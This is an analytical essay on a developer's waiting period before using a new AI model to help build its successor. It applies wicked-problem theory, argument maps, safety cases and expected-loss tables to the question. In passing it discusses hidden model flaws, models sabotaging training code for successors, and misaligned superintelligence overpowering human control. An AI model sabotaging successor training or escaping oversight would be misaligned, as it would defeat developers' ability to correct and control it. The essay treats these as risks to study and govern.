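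Rittel and Webber illustrated the one-shot property with a freeway, which a city cannot build just to see how it works. A developer can try a 14-day wait and then drop it. Using a new model immediately is harder to reverse, because a model with a hidden flaw may write training code or grade answers for its successor before anyone finds the flaw, and the developer might then have to discard both models. A federal law requiring 90 days would also be harder to undo than Anthropic's rule, since companies would plan their computing and release dates around it.

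Testing a solution is easy for narrow aims and very hard for broad ones. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the delay to the next pre-training run helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That result came quickly, but the count doesn't show how many issues mattered or how many the company would have found anyway.

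The effect of the 14-day wait on the pace of AI development would be much harder to see. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR attributes 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance with code, though with substantial uncertainty. Suppose that progress has doubled from 1 unit a month to 2, so that AI assistance supplies 0.8 of the 2 units, and that a new model arrives every 91 days. If all AI assistance stopped for 14 of those days, progress over the 91 days would fall by 14/91 × 0.8/2, or about 6 percent. The real loss would be smaller, since older models stay in use. A change that small would be hard to detect with estimates as uncertain as METR's, and outsiders can't check those estimates properly because Anthropic redacted the evidence METR considered most useful.

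The dispute over METR's study also shows how the remedy depends on which explanation is accepted. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind questioned the study's rigour or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. If spending is the main cause of the gains in capabilities, a cap on computing power would slow development more than any waiting period.

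Four properties therefore hold fully, five hold partly and one hardly holds. Turning this count into a score would be a mistake. Gruetzemacher (2018), in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, follows the management scholar John Camillus in treating the properties as aids to judgement rather than tests. The properties also overlap. Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, observes that a problem with no clear definition and no end point can hardly have a final test, so counting these as three separate properties would count much the same difficulty three times.

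### Super wicked problems

To account for climate change, *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (Levin, Cashore and colleagues, 2012) adds four features to the original idea of a wicked problem: time is running out, the people who cause the problem are also trying to solve it, no central authority can deal with it, and policymakers discount the future irrationally.

A deadline matters because the losers of a political dispute can usually try again, and a deadline can take away that chance. Supporters of universal health care in the United States failed in 1993 and tried again under President Obama. Climate campaigners cannot count on a second attempt, since the atmosphere keeps warming in the meantime. Whether developers face a similar deadline depends on a disputed forecast. According to Hyperdimensional, Anthropic disclosed before its share sale that it might "imminently" meet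 its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. But in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley of University College London calls it "nonsense" to expect AI to start producing better and better AI by itself. He argues that it would also have to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Published experiments are still modest. In one, a system tried out training techniques on a language model with 30 billion parameters over four rounds and slightly raised the model's benchmark performance.

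Anthropic seems a clear example of a party that both causes the problem and tries to solve it, since it builds the models and wrote the waiting rule. But the resemblance to climate change is limited, because Levin and colleagues had in mind a problem to which every driver and householder contributes. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and a government could regulate them far more easily than it could change the daily habits of a whole population.

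Whether the problem lacks a central authority depends on who is deciding. No institution can make both American and Chinese companies wait, but Anthropic can bind itself, and Congress could bind American developers.

Irrational discounting is the hardest feature to establish. Levin and colleagues compare governments to a smoker who knows on Monday that he will give in to cravings on Thursday, and so needs someone to hide the cigarettes. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but has adopted one of 14, which Global News treats as a sign of the pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors. The shorter wait could reflect the smoker's weakness, or it could be a sensible response to rivals who will not wait. Unlike a smoker who quits alone, a company that waits alone during a race may not benefit. If rivals are the reason, Anthropic needs self-control less than it needs a rule that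 binds its competitors. Levin and colleagues could also call climate policy irrational because governments had agreed on a temperature limit and then failed to act on it, whereas AI developers and governments have no comparable target.

### What the idea has added to AI policy

Gruetzemacher divides AI policy into a hierarchy of interconnected problems. Policy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, is at the top. Mass job automation and military AI come next, and he considers all three super wicked. At the bottom he puts problems such as algorithmic accountability, which he calls merely wicked and leaves aside because he considers their effects on society marginal by comparison. Timnit Gebru and others who put present harms first would reject that ordering. To rank the problems this way, Gruetzemacher had to assume a view of what the problem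 is, as Rittel and Webber would have predicted.

Gruetzemacher's point about entanglement doesn't depend on the ordering. Job losses could bring to power a government that abandons earlier agreements on AI safety, so a well-designed safety rule can fail because of labour policy. He also thinks the incentives are worse than in climate policy, where he says everyone benefits from cooperation. This overstates the contrast, since a country can also gain by leaving emission cuts to others.

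Doker finds all ten properties in AGI and calls it the epitome of a wicked problem. Some of the properties fit only loosely. Rittel and Webber's missing stopping rule concerned the planner's work, but Doker applies it mainly to AGI itself, which might keep evolving without a natural end point. A regulator can't use that forecast to decide when to stop regulating. Doker cites the European Union's decision to leave AGI out of the AI Act as evidence that every attempt is final, though a legislature can amend an act. Doker also states that nobody had yet applied the theory to AGI, overlooking Gruetzemacher's paper from seven years earlier.

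*The wicked problem of AI governance*, a paper from Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, attributes the way AI develops to an economic system based on maximising profit. On that account, a waiting period treats a symptom of a larger problem. Rittel and Webber advised planners to tackle a problem at as high a level as they could, but warned that higher-level problems are harder to act on. For example, a developer can decide next week how long to wait, but it cannot reform the economy.

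Other writers have used similar ideas to change how people work on AI rather than to classify it. Roel Dobbe, Thomas Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz argue in their 2021 article on hard choices in AI that mathematics alone cannot remove the vagueness from debates about safety, so developers should give the people affected a way to raise objections at each stage. Anthropic's phrase about models that advance the frontier is vague in this way. Hin-Yan Liu and Matthijs Maas argue in *solving x* that governance has concentrated on clear problems defined in advance. They consider this necessary but insufficient, and want policymakers to work on "problem-finding" as well. Gavin Leech and colleagues put more faith in ordinary research. Their 2024 survey of ten hard problems in AI treats some parts of them as factual questions that researchers can answer.

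### The case against the label

Levin and colleagues concede that wicked problems "arguably describe most policy problems". If so, the term gives a policymaker little guidance. Daviter (2017) notes that it originally referred mainly to complex and enduring issues of social policy. The political scientist Guy Peters complained, also in 2017, that it had become a fad. He argued that many problems called wicked would not meet a strict reading of the criteria, and he wanted researchers to check how difficult even the standard examples were.

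In 2019, Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe went further and rejected the concept of wicked problems altogether. They argued that no line separates wicked problems from tame ones, because every policy problem is open to question to some degree. In their view, some problems are harder than others largely because of the political distance between the people involved, both in their ideas and in their ability to work together. They also disputed Rittel and Webber's contrast with natural science, since scientists disagree about how to frame their problems too.

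John Alford and Brian Head made the most practical criticism in 2017, when they argued that writers on wicked problems tend to treat each one as an intractable whole and to measure success against a complete transformation that no policy could achieve. A government can then excuse doing nothing, because every available step looks like a failure. Alford and Head instead classify problems by how clear the problem and its solution are, and by how far the parties' knowledge, interests and values conflict. A technically baffling problem that causes little political conflict calls for different treatment from one that is simple to describe but bitterly contested.

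Defenders can reply that the ten properties were only ever prompts for judgement. This reply answers Peters's point about strict criteria, but it makes the concept nearly impossible to refute. If a problem can lack any of the properties and still be wicked, calling it wicked conveys very little.

Defenders can also say that the theory does not recommend inaction. Doker argues that waiting for a comprehensive framework before acting will ensure failure, and that regulators must accept imperfect strategies. But the advice to govern AI in a "dynamic, iterative and flexible" way contains no date, number or duty. A company that dislikes a 90-day wait could endorse that advice and still argue that the problem is too complex for any fixed period.

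The best reply is to drop the sharp division between wicked and tame problems and treat wickedness as a matter of degree. Head suggested in 2008 that a problem is wicked when it scores high on complexity, uncertainty and divergence between the parties. Gruetzemacher also favours this scheme, which works better on the parts of a problem than on the whole. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Part of the waiting question | Complexity | Uncertainty | Divergence | Treatment |
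|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company keep its own rule? | Low | Low | Low | Audit it |
| Does safety research during the wait find faults that earlier tests missed? | Medium | Medium | Low | Run the wait and count the faults |
| How much does the newest model speed up work on its successor? | High | High | Medium | Let an independent evaluator measure it and publish the evidence |
| How much delay should society accept for a lower risk of catastrophe? | High | High | High | Negotiate, then let an accountable body decide |

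This meets most of Alford and Head's objection, because the difficulty of the last row is no excuse for delaying the audit in the first row. It doesn't fully answer Turnbull and Hoppe, because the parties may disagree about which parts make up the question. An evaluator's list, for example, will probably leave out workers' losses unless someone who speaks for workers helps to write it.

Vermaas argues in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas* that these dilemmas arise from how institutions are set up, so no better administrative method can resolve them, and that officials should treat public opposition as a chance to learn. A company that wrote its own rule for its own research has good reason to take this seriously, because classifying the question, however carefully, would not give outsiders a say in the answer.

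### Turning the diagnosis into instructions

When the parties cannot agree on the problem, whoever decides should write down at least two rival statements of it and judge each option against all of them. A good statement names the harm and how it comes about, but not the remedy. "The company has no waiting period" describes only the absence of one solution. The waiting dispute supports at least three statements:

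- New models speed up work on their successors faster than people learn to control them. This is close to Amodei's view.
- Developers may hand control over AI development to AI. The author of *Iron Makes Iron* supports laws against this, but regards the use of AI to improve AI as a long-standing practice that regulators should not treat as a disease.
- Companies make claims about self-improvement that outsiders cannot check, while they have shares to sell. Salvaggio points towards this one by noting that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and that its publication came shortly before the company's stock market debut.

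The 14-day wait helps a little with the first problem. It barely affects the second, because people could lose control of development just as easily after the wait. It helps with the third only if the company publishes what it learns. An embedded evaluator who checks that staff still review the changes AI makes to training, and who can publish the results, would help with all three. A developer that had written down only the first statement might never have noticed this difference. The developer should also ask an outsider to look for a problem that none of the statements covers, in the spirit of Liu and Maas.

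Since a wicked problem has no stopping rule, the decision-maker should set a review date when it adopts the measure. Rittel and Webber observed that planners otherwise stop when they run out of time, money or patience. For the waiting rule, the review might sensibly come after the second model it covers or after six months, whichever comes first.

When an intervention would have lasting effects, it makes sense to try a reversible step first. Levin and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice. They want policymakers to ask how a measure can become hard to reverse, how support for it can grow among the people it covers, and how it can spread to others. Benjamin Cashore, one of Levin's co-authors, looks for levers that are "easy to pull" but "hard to reverse", according to the International Public Policy Association (IPPA). A waiting rule that Anthropic can drop whenever a competitor catches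 up is easy to adopt but just as easy to reverse, so it gives little protection when the company would be most tempted to abandon it.

Reversible steps make sense when people don't yet know whether a measure works, and sticky ones when they know it works but expect their resolve to weaken. Nobody yet knows whether a 14-day wait does much good, which favours a reversible trial. But a company can make the number of days easy to change while making the duty to explain a change hard to escape. For instance, it could let itself lengthen the wait freely but promise to shorten it only after METR has published an opinion. Levin and colleagues leave room for this. They note that officials can adjust a policy's settings, such as a speed limit, far more easily than its goals, and they prefer small measures that tighten over time to a single sweeping law. If the trial shows that the wait is useful, the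 company can ask Congress to make it binding.

### Choosing who takes charge

The management scholar Nancy Roberts argued in 2000 that the right approach to a wicked problem depends on who holds power. If a few people hold it, they can use an authoritative strategy and decide for everyone. If many parties hold it and fight over it, the result is a competitive strategy, in which each pushes its own solution. If many hold it and are willing to share it, they can collaborate.

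Anthropic's 14-day rule is an authoritative strategy. A few executives could adopt it quickly because they did not have to satisfy Meta, Congress or the Chinese government. This approach suits emergencies and small, reversible steps. However, a small group can miss things that other people would have told it, and the rule applies only to Anthropic.

Competition between Anthropic and OpenAI has given policymakers two worked-out schemes to compare, in the rival essays the companies published on 30 November. But competitors also hide things from each other. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on the ground that it might help other companies develop similar techniques, so those companies' safety staff can't learn from it. Competition is a reasonable way to find better tests or monitoring methods, but a poor way to set the length of a wait, because each company gains if its own wait is shorter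 than its rivals'.

Rittel leaned towards collaboration and wanted the people a plan affects to help make it. He also helped devise a way of mapping their arguments. Collaboration works when the parties need one another's information or consent and have time to talk. But it is slow, and it fails when one party's fixed belief rules out what another requires. Aaron Scher's institute wants work on superintelligence to stop, while Gao Wen considers development paramount, and no number of days would satisfy both. Roberts found that people often turn to collaboration only after the other two strategies have failed, which is worrying if Amodei is right about how little time there is.

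A regulator can use different strategies for different parts of the dispute. It can leave the 14-day trial to the company's own authority and let developers compete to produce better monitoring. An industry-wide wait of 60 to 90 days would need collaboration to settle its terms, because each developer knows things about its own research that the others and the regulator don't. It would then need an authority to enforce it, because a company that cheated could gain up to three months on the rest with every model.

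## Mapping the arguments

Supporters and critics of a waiting period have given their reasons in essays, interviews and forum posts, often in reply to something the other side said elsewhere. An argument map puts these reasons in one diagram, which shows each claim with the reasons for and against it. A decision-maker can then see which objections nobody has answered, and parties who have agreed to collaborate can correct a single record.

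### Four kinds of map

| Kind of map | What it records | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue map | Questions, possible answers, and arguments for and against each answer | The parties still disagree about what the question is |
| Premise-and-conclusion map | The premises an argument needs, including unstated ones, and what each objection attacks | A few arguments carry most of the weight and people keep talking past each other |
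| Claims-argument-evidence structure | One main claim, the smaller claims under it and the evidence for them | Someone has to show that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use |
| Probabilistic map | How the probability of each claim depends on other claims | The parties accept the structure but disagree about how likely its parts are |

Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel described the issue-based information system in 1970. In this system, an issue is a question, a position is a possible answer to it, and an argument supports or opposes a position. Anyone can raise a new question about any part of the map, including its starting question. The system suits wicked problems because the parties can begin mapping before they agree on what the problem is.

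Jeff Conklin, who helped build software for these maps in the 1980s, later developed a way of using them to run meetings, which he calls dialogue mapping. A facilitator types each contribution into a map on a shared screen and asks the speaker whether the wording is right. If someone says two weeks is a joke, the facilitator might write "Two weeks is too short to find serious faults" as an objection to the 14-day option, and then ask how long would be enough. People who can see their point on the screen have less reason to repeat it, and others can dispute it without attacking the person who made it.

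An issue map shows that a reason supports an option, but not how. A premise-and-conclusion map splits the reason into premises that must all hold, so readers can see what an objection targets. For example, a critic who says that METR overestimated how much AI speeds up research is denying a premise. Another critic may accept that premise but doubt that withholding the new model would slow the company much, because researchers would just use the previous model in the meantime.

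A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Engineers often divide it into claims, argument and evidence. The main claim might be that a new model is safe enough to write training code for its successor under human review. A supporting claim might be that reviewers catch sabotaged code, with test results as the evidence. The argument is the reasoning for why the supporting claims would establish the main one. Engineers then look for "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim or the step from one claim to another.

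This layout gives outsiders something specific to challenge. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, a finding that did not require METR to show that the risk was high.

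A serious weakness of safety cases is that their writers usually want the conclusion they are arguing for. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and 14 people died, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the case as paperwork and missed the danger.

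*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) presents the largest probabilistic map of the AI debate, building on an earlier diagram of crucial disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The map covers possible routes to advanced AI, how suddenly capabilities might grow, what safety research could change and how people might lose control of AI. An arrow from one claim to another means that learning about the first should change the estimate of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. Users can enter their own probabilities and see how the outcomes change.

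Simpler diagrams can include probabilities too. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that fault trees are easy to follow but handle feedback and shared causes poorly, so it uses Bayesian networks, which show how each probability depends on others. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that people dispute the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios as well as the numbers. If the parties disagree about what causes what, they should draw separate maps before anyone adds probabilities.

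### A map of the 14-day question

1. Write the main question without building in anyone's answer: "Should a developer wait 14 days before using a new model in its own research?" Give related questions, such as who decides whether a model is covered, their own place on the map.
2. List every position that a party holds, including any that rejects the question.
3. Under each position, write the supports and objections as single sentences and note who holds them.
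4. Attach each objection to the exact sentence it attacks, and merge duplicates.
5. Split the most important arguments into premises.
6. Mark the cruxes and the parties for whom they are cruxes.
7. Show the map to the parties and correct it.

A first version, with one support and one objection for each position, might look like this.

| Position | Support | Objection | Crux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model at once | Earlier tests already catch serious faults | A hidden flaw could get into the successor's training code | Do earlier tests miss serious faults? |
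| Wait 14 days | Safety researchers can study the model before it helps build its successor | Two weeks is too short to find a well-hidden fault | Does safety research find such faults within 14 days? |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | People need more time to learn to control each new model | Rivals who don't wait could catch up | How much of its lead would the developer lose? |
| Wait for a safeguard condition | What a model can do matters more than the calendar | A developer may not know in advance when a model will cross a limit | Can a test show reliably that safeguards are adequate? |
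| Stop building successors | Nobody knows how to control AI far smarter than people | Less careful developers would continue | Would other developers stop too? |

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) gives language models a format for cruxes that also works for people. A crux has to be a neutral question with two contradictory answers, one assumed by each side, and it cannot be the conclusion itself. For the 14-day wait, the question is whether safety researchers often find serious new faults within two weeks of getting a model. Supporters of the wait assume that researchers do, while critics who want to use the model at once assume that such finds are rare.

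The same question may be a crux for one party and irrelevant to another. Whether other developers would stop matters a great deal to Amodei, but not to Olle Häggström, who would want a company to delay either way.

The map also shows that the first two positions depend on closely related facts. Counting the faults that earlier tests missed but safety researchers find during the wait would help settle both, but would do little to settle whether to stop altogether.

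Timnit Gebru and others who put present harms first don't fit in any row, because they think the main question is a distraction. In an issue map, the facilitator can record their challenge as a new question linked to the main one: "Which harms should the developer and the regulator deal with first?" A premise-and-conclusion map or a safety case has no natural place for this challenge.

### Multiplying premises

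The argument that a 14-day wait protects the successor needs at least five premises:

1. The new model has a serious fault that earlier tests missed.
2. Safety researchers find the fault within 14 days.
3. The developer fixes or contains it before using the model on the successor.
4. Without the wait, the fault would have damaged the successor.
5. Versions of the model that researchers used during training have not already done the damage.

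Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has a probability of 80 percent. The probability that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. But this is correct only if each figure is conditional on the earlier premises being true:

P(A₁ and … and A₅) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × P(A₄ | A₁, A₂, A₃) × P(A₅ | A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄)

The bar means "given that", so the figure for the second premise must be the chance that researchers find a fault that earlier tests have missed. Someone thinking of ordinary faults may say 80 percent, when the figure for such a well-hidden fault should be 30 percent. Correcting this lowers the product from 33 percent to about 12 percent (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

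Multiplying the premises' separate probabilities can also give too low a figure, because one premise being true can make another more likely. For example, a developer good enough to find a hidden fault in two weeks is probably good enough to contain it. If the first of five premises has an 80 percent chance of being true, and each later one has a 95 percent chance once the earlier ones are true, the joint probability is 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or about 65 percent. Multiplying five separate figures of 80 percent gives about 33 percent. Those five figures alone are compatible with any joint probability from zero, if each premise fails in a different fifth of cases, to 80 percent, if they all fail in the same cases.

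Such estimates can be too low because of an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". A writer can make almost any claim look unlikely by dividing it into many steps, because people rarely give a step a probability close to 100 percent. Splitting one of the five premises into two, each at 80 percent, reduces the product from 33 to 26 percent even if nothing has been learned. There may also be other good reasons to wait, so the product isn't the probability that waiting is right. If two independent arguments each have a 33 percent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 55 percent.

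The best-known chain of this sort in AI safety comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The first of its six premises is that people can build AI that plans and acts strategically, and the last is that a seizure of power by such AI would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave the premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each conditional on the earlier ones, which multiply to about a 5 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

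*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, from the MTAIR project, ran the estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers through the same chain. The median result was 9.15 percent. A curve fitted to the reviewers' answers put about a tenth of experts above 17 percent and a twentieth above 27 percent. The model has no result for a few reviewers who were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith had divided up the problem, and averaging the other reviewers' estimates does not address their objection.

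### Does mapping improve reasoning or decisions?

The best evidence on argument mapping is about students who learn to make the maps. In a 2018 study, Simon Cullen and colleagues followed Princeton students who spent a 12-week seminar diagramming the structure of philosophical arguments. The students' scores on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group's, enough to move an average student above about three quarters of that group. But the students chose to take the seminar and received individual feedback every week, so the diagrams may not explain the whole difference.

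In 2007, Claudia Álvarez pooled studies of critical-thinking courses and found that students gained about 0.8 standard deviations in a semester with intensive argument mapping, compared with roughly 0.3 in other philosophy courses on critical thinking. Many of the mapping studies had no control group, and some came from people who had developed mapping software.

Reading someone else's map seems to help less than building one. In a 2010 experiment by Christopher Dwyer and colleagues, psychology students who read an argument as a map remembered more of it than those who read it as text, but they understood it no better. A developer's executives should therefore build part of the map themselves instead of getting a finished one from their staff.

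The field evidence for issue maps is encouraging but limited. Around 1990, a software team at the American computer company NCR recorded its design discussions as questions, positions and arguments. K. C. Burgess Yakemovic and Conklin reported that reviewing these notes uncovered several design errors, and estimated that catching them early saved three to six times what the note-keeping had cost. Conklin also described a group at the utility Southern California Edison that used issue maps for about ten years. But he made his living promoting the method, and one group that kept using it is little evidence of how many others gave up. Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall argued in 1999 that users often resist such systems because they have to classify their thoughts before they have finished thinking. A facilitator does much of the classifying for them, but gains influence over the result.

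Gregor Betz and Sebastian Cacean mapped the ethical debate about climate engineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, for Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research. Their study is the closest precedent for mapping the AI dispute for a government. They reconstructed the arguments from the literature and showed how they supported or attacked one another, without saying which side was right. An official could start from a few moral principles and see which arguments someone who held them would have to accept or reject. The map also showed which scientific findings mattered to which moral arguments. The study did not test whether officials made better decisions with the map.

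*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a more dramatic success with a quantitative model. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had fought for decades over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. A decision model moved the discussion to specific assumptions, objectives and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations then agreed on a plan that became state law. This account comes from advocates of such models. The dispute was also about platforms that already existed, whereas the AI dispute is about systems that nobody has built.

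In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried a safety-case method on decisions about AI. They were worried that AI can now write convincing safety cases that nobody involved understands. In their method, decision-makers have to show that they understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for choosing it over the alternatives. The tests include predicting how the argument would change in new circumstances and finding flaws that an expert has planted in a document.

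Most of the trial concerned a fictional robotics company that wanted a Google coding agent to write safety-critical software. A team of four worked on it for 12 weeks. The team began with Google DeepMind's safety case for the model, which covered only Google's internal use and, on the reviewers' reading, only harms above $1 billion. The robotics company cared about losses above $10 million. By the end, the decision had narrowed from deploying the agent to investing in controls and evidence for a later decision. The team recorded that the decision-maker did not understand where a 1 in 10,000 risk figure came from, although the decision depended on that figure.

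Barrett and colleagues then sketched the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a treaty against building superintelligence. They divided its central claim into four:

- Current techniques can produce superintelligence.
- Systems built this way would not be aligned with human survival.
- A misaligned superintelligence would overpower human control.
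- The first lethal failure would be final.

The sketch showed that even if all four claims are true, the case for the treaty needs two more: that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now. The book argues for these much less fully. The map is useful because it shows where someone could accept the prediction and still reject the policy.

The trial provides no evidence that decision-makers understood more as a result. Barrett and colleagues devised tests only for the robotics case, nobody took them, and there was no comparison group. A developer could easily try some of these tests before adopting a waiting rule. For instance, an executive could write down what the company should do if three waits in a row reveal no serious faults, and the safety team could check whether the answer fits the argument for the rule.

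### Maps made by language models

Language models can draft an argument map in minutes, but their accuracy depends on which part of the work is measured. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) reports 92.5 percent accuracy in finding an argument's conclusion. Its evaluation of the links between claims left out counterarguments and unstated premises, which matter most in a dispute.

A model can also produce a logically valid argument that the original writer never made. In *ReviewScore* (2025), models given one attempt to reconstruct arguments from academic reviews mostly failed to make them both valid and faithful to the source, so the system checks and revises each reconstruction up to ten times. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) uses similar checks. A human expert found that 207 of 209 translations into formal logic were correct, but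 that the model judged faithfulness correctly only 89 percent of the time. Logic software can catch an invalid argument, but the person who made the argument is the best judge of whether the map represents it fairly.

*Stakeholder Suite* (Chenene, Rouhier and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that maps public debates about energy projects for the French company ENGIE. Ten people used it on nine projects, and users judged 75 percent of about 200 extracted arguments relevant or useful. An automatic checker caught three quarters of the arguments that their sources didn't support, but it rejected more than half of the supported ones. Of the arguments it passed, 23 percent were unsupported. When the tool classified the views of particular stakeholders, it scored 0.94 out of 1 on opponents and only 0.63 on supporters. A regulator who relied on such a map could easily misjudge how much support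 a waiting rule has.

Probabilities are even harder to map. The thesis *AMTAIR* presents a system that turns texts on AI risk into probabilistic maps. It processed a paper in under two minutes, while two people needed four to six hours each. The people largely agreed on the structure, but their probabilities for the same link differed by as much as 30 percentage points. The thesis says the system would be useful at 70 to 80 percent structural accuracy, but leaves systematic measurement to future work. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a language model rated the usefulness of an AI that had mastered a hacking benchmark substantially lower than human experts did.

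For now, a sensible division of labour is to have a model collect claims, each with its source passage, and have people draw the links between them. The parties should approve the wording of their own claims and supply their own probabilities.

### How maps go wrong

A map of the arguments can name a party without including any argument that the party itself made. The table of positions above has no argument from workers whose jobs depend on how fast AI improves, and an analyst who added one might guess wrong about what they want. A reviewer can look for such gaps by checking who supplied each claim. If the only objections attributed to a party came from its opponents, someone should ask the party for its own.

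The facilitator's framing is harder to spot, because a well-made map looks neutral. Asking the 14-day question presupposes that the developer decides and that the answer is a number of days. A reviewer can give the original notes to a second mapmaker, chosen by a party that dislikes the first map, and compare the two maps' main questions and omissions. Barrett and colleagues also suggest asking whether the map hides the views of dissenting experts, or is coherent only because someone narrowed the boundaries of the system. A map of the waiting rule that ignored early versions of the model would fail the second test.

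Maps can also make one reason look like several. The objections "Rivals will catch up", "China will win" and "careful developers will lose influence" all depend on the premise that a developer loses much of its lead by waiting a long time. A reviewer can find such overlaps by removing one premise and checking how many arguments fail without it.

The usual complaint about probabilistic maps is false precision. *Discussion*, a later chapter of the AMTAIR thesis, responds that the system's design addresses this, for instance by representing uncertainty explicitly. But a stated range can be as unfounded as a single figure. Another chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, lists six probabilities for Carlsmith's argument, which differ from the ones he gave. Their product is 6.4 percent, but the chapter gives the overall probability as 5 percent.

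A reviewer should redo the arithmetic, check where each number came from, and vary each number by as much as informed people disagree about it. If one of the five premises about the wait has a probability of 50 percent instead of 80, the product falls from 33 to 20 percent. If a change of that size would alter the decision, the map should show a range.

All of this is harder to check in a large map. A yes-or-no claim that depends on three others needs eight conditional probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. According to *Research Proposal*, a funding application for AMTAIR, the MTAIR map took intensive manual work, stayed largely static, required specialised software and mostly blended different worldviews into one. The applicants wanted money to fix these problems, but their criticisms are plausible for any map that tries to cover a whole field. A reviewer can ask someone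 new to the map to find the strongest objection to the developer's preferred option. If that takes more than a few minutes, the developer should put the cruxes and unanswered objections on a single page and keep the full map as a reference.

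## Comparing interventions without agreed probabilities or weights

An argument map shows why each party prefers its option, but it doesn't rank the options. Ranking is easiest when everyone agrees how likely each outcome is, and the parties to the waiting dispute don't agree on that. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where a decision-maker knows the probabilities, from uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown or don't exist. *AI under great uncertainty* (Nordström, 2021) describes a harder class of decisions, in which people may not know what the options are, what could follow from them or what the problem includes. Nordström was writing about AI in public services, but a developer deciding whether to wait is in much the same position.

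Several methods can still help. They differ in what the parties have to agree on before they start.

| Method | Which option it favours | What the parties must agree on | What they can disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | The one with the lowest average loss, weighted by probability | Probabilities and losses | Nothing, unless each party does its own calculation |
| Multi-criteria scoring | The one with the highest weighted score | How each option scores on each criterion | How much each criterion matters |
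| Minimax regret | The one whose worst regret is smallest | Losses, and the list of cases and options | Probabilities |
| Robust decision making | One that does acceptably under a wide range of assumptions | A model to test the options with, and what counts as acceptable | Probabilities and many of the model's inputs |
| Option value | One that leaves later choices open | That an early step will teach them something they can act on | How dangerous the work is |

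### Expected loss

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer and its critics have agreed on the losses in the table below. The losses run from 0 to 100 and cover everything the parties care about, from a catastrophe to delayed medicines. "Carrying on" means immediately using a new model to help build its successor. The table omits the 60-to-90-day wait for brevity.

| Option | AI research outruns oversight | Progress speeds up but people can monitor it | No marked speed-up |
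|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 15 | 0 |
| 14-day wait | 80 | 12 | 2 |
| Safeguard condition | 40 | 10 | 8 |
| Stop | 20 | 35 | 40 |

An option's expected loss is the sum of its losses in each case, each multiplied by the probability of that case. For someone who gives the three cases probabilities of 1, 29 and 70 percent, the expected loss from carrying on is 0.01 × 100 + 0.29 × 15 + 0.70 × 0 = 5.35 points. The next table shows the same calculation for three parties.

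| Party and its probabilities | Carry on | 14-day wait | Safeguard condition | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least worried: 1%, 29%, 70% | 5.35 | 5.68 | 8.9 | 38.35 |
| Middle: 30%, 50%, 20% | 37.5 | 30.4 | 18.6 | 31.5 |
| Most worried: 70%, 20%, 10% | 73 | 58.6 | 30.8 | 25 |

The parties agree on every loss but still choose differently. The least worried party wants to carry on, the middle one wants the safeguard condition, and the most worried wants to stop. But the least worried party would lose only 0.33 points by accepting the 14-day wait.

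The same table shows which disagreements about probabilities affect the choice. If p is the probability that AI research outruns oversight, and the two milder cases stay in the ratio of 29 to 70, carrying on has an expected loss of 100p + 4.39(1 − p) and the 14-day wait has one of 80p + 4.93(1 − p). These are equal when p is about 2.6 percent. Carrying on is best below that, the 14-day wait from there to 8.4 percent, the safeguard condition from 8.4 to 60 percent, and stopping above 60 percent. Someone who puts p at 10 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both would choose the safeguard condition. Someone at 1 percent would carry on, so their disagreement with the person at 10 percent affects the choice even though their estimates are closer.

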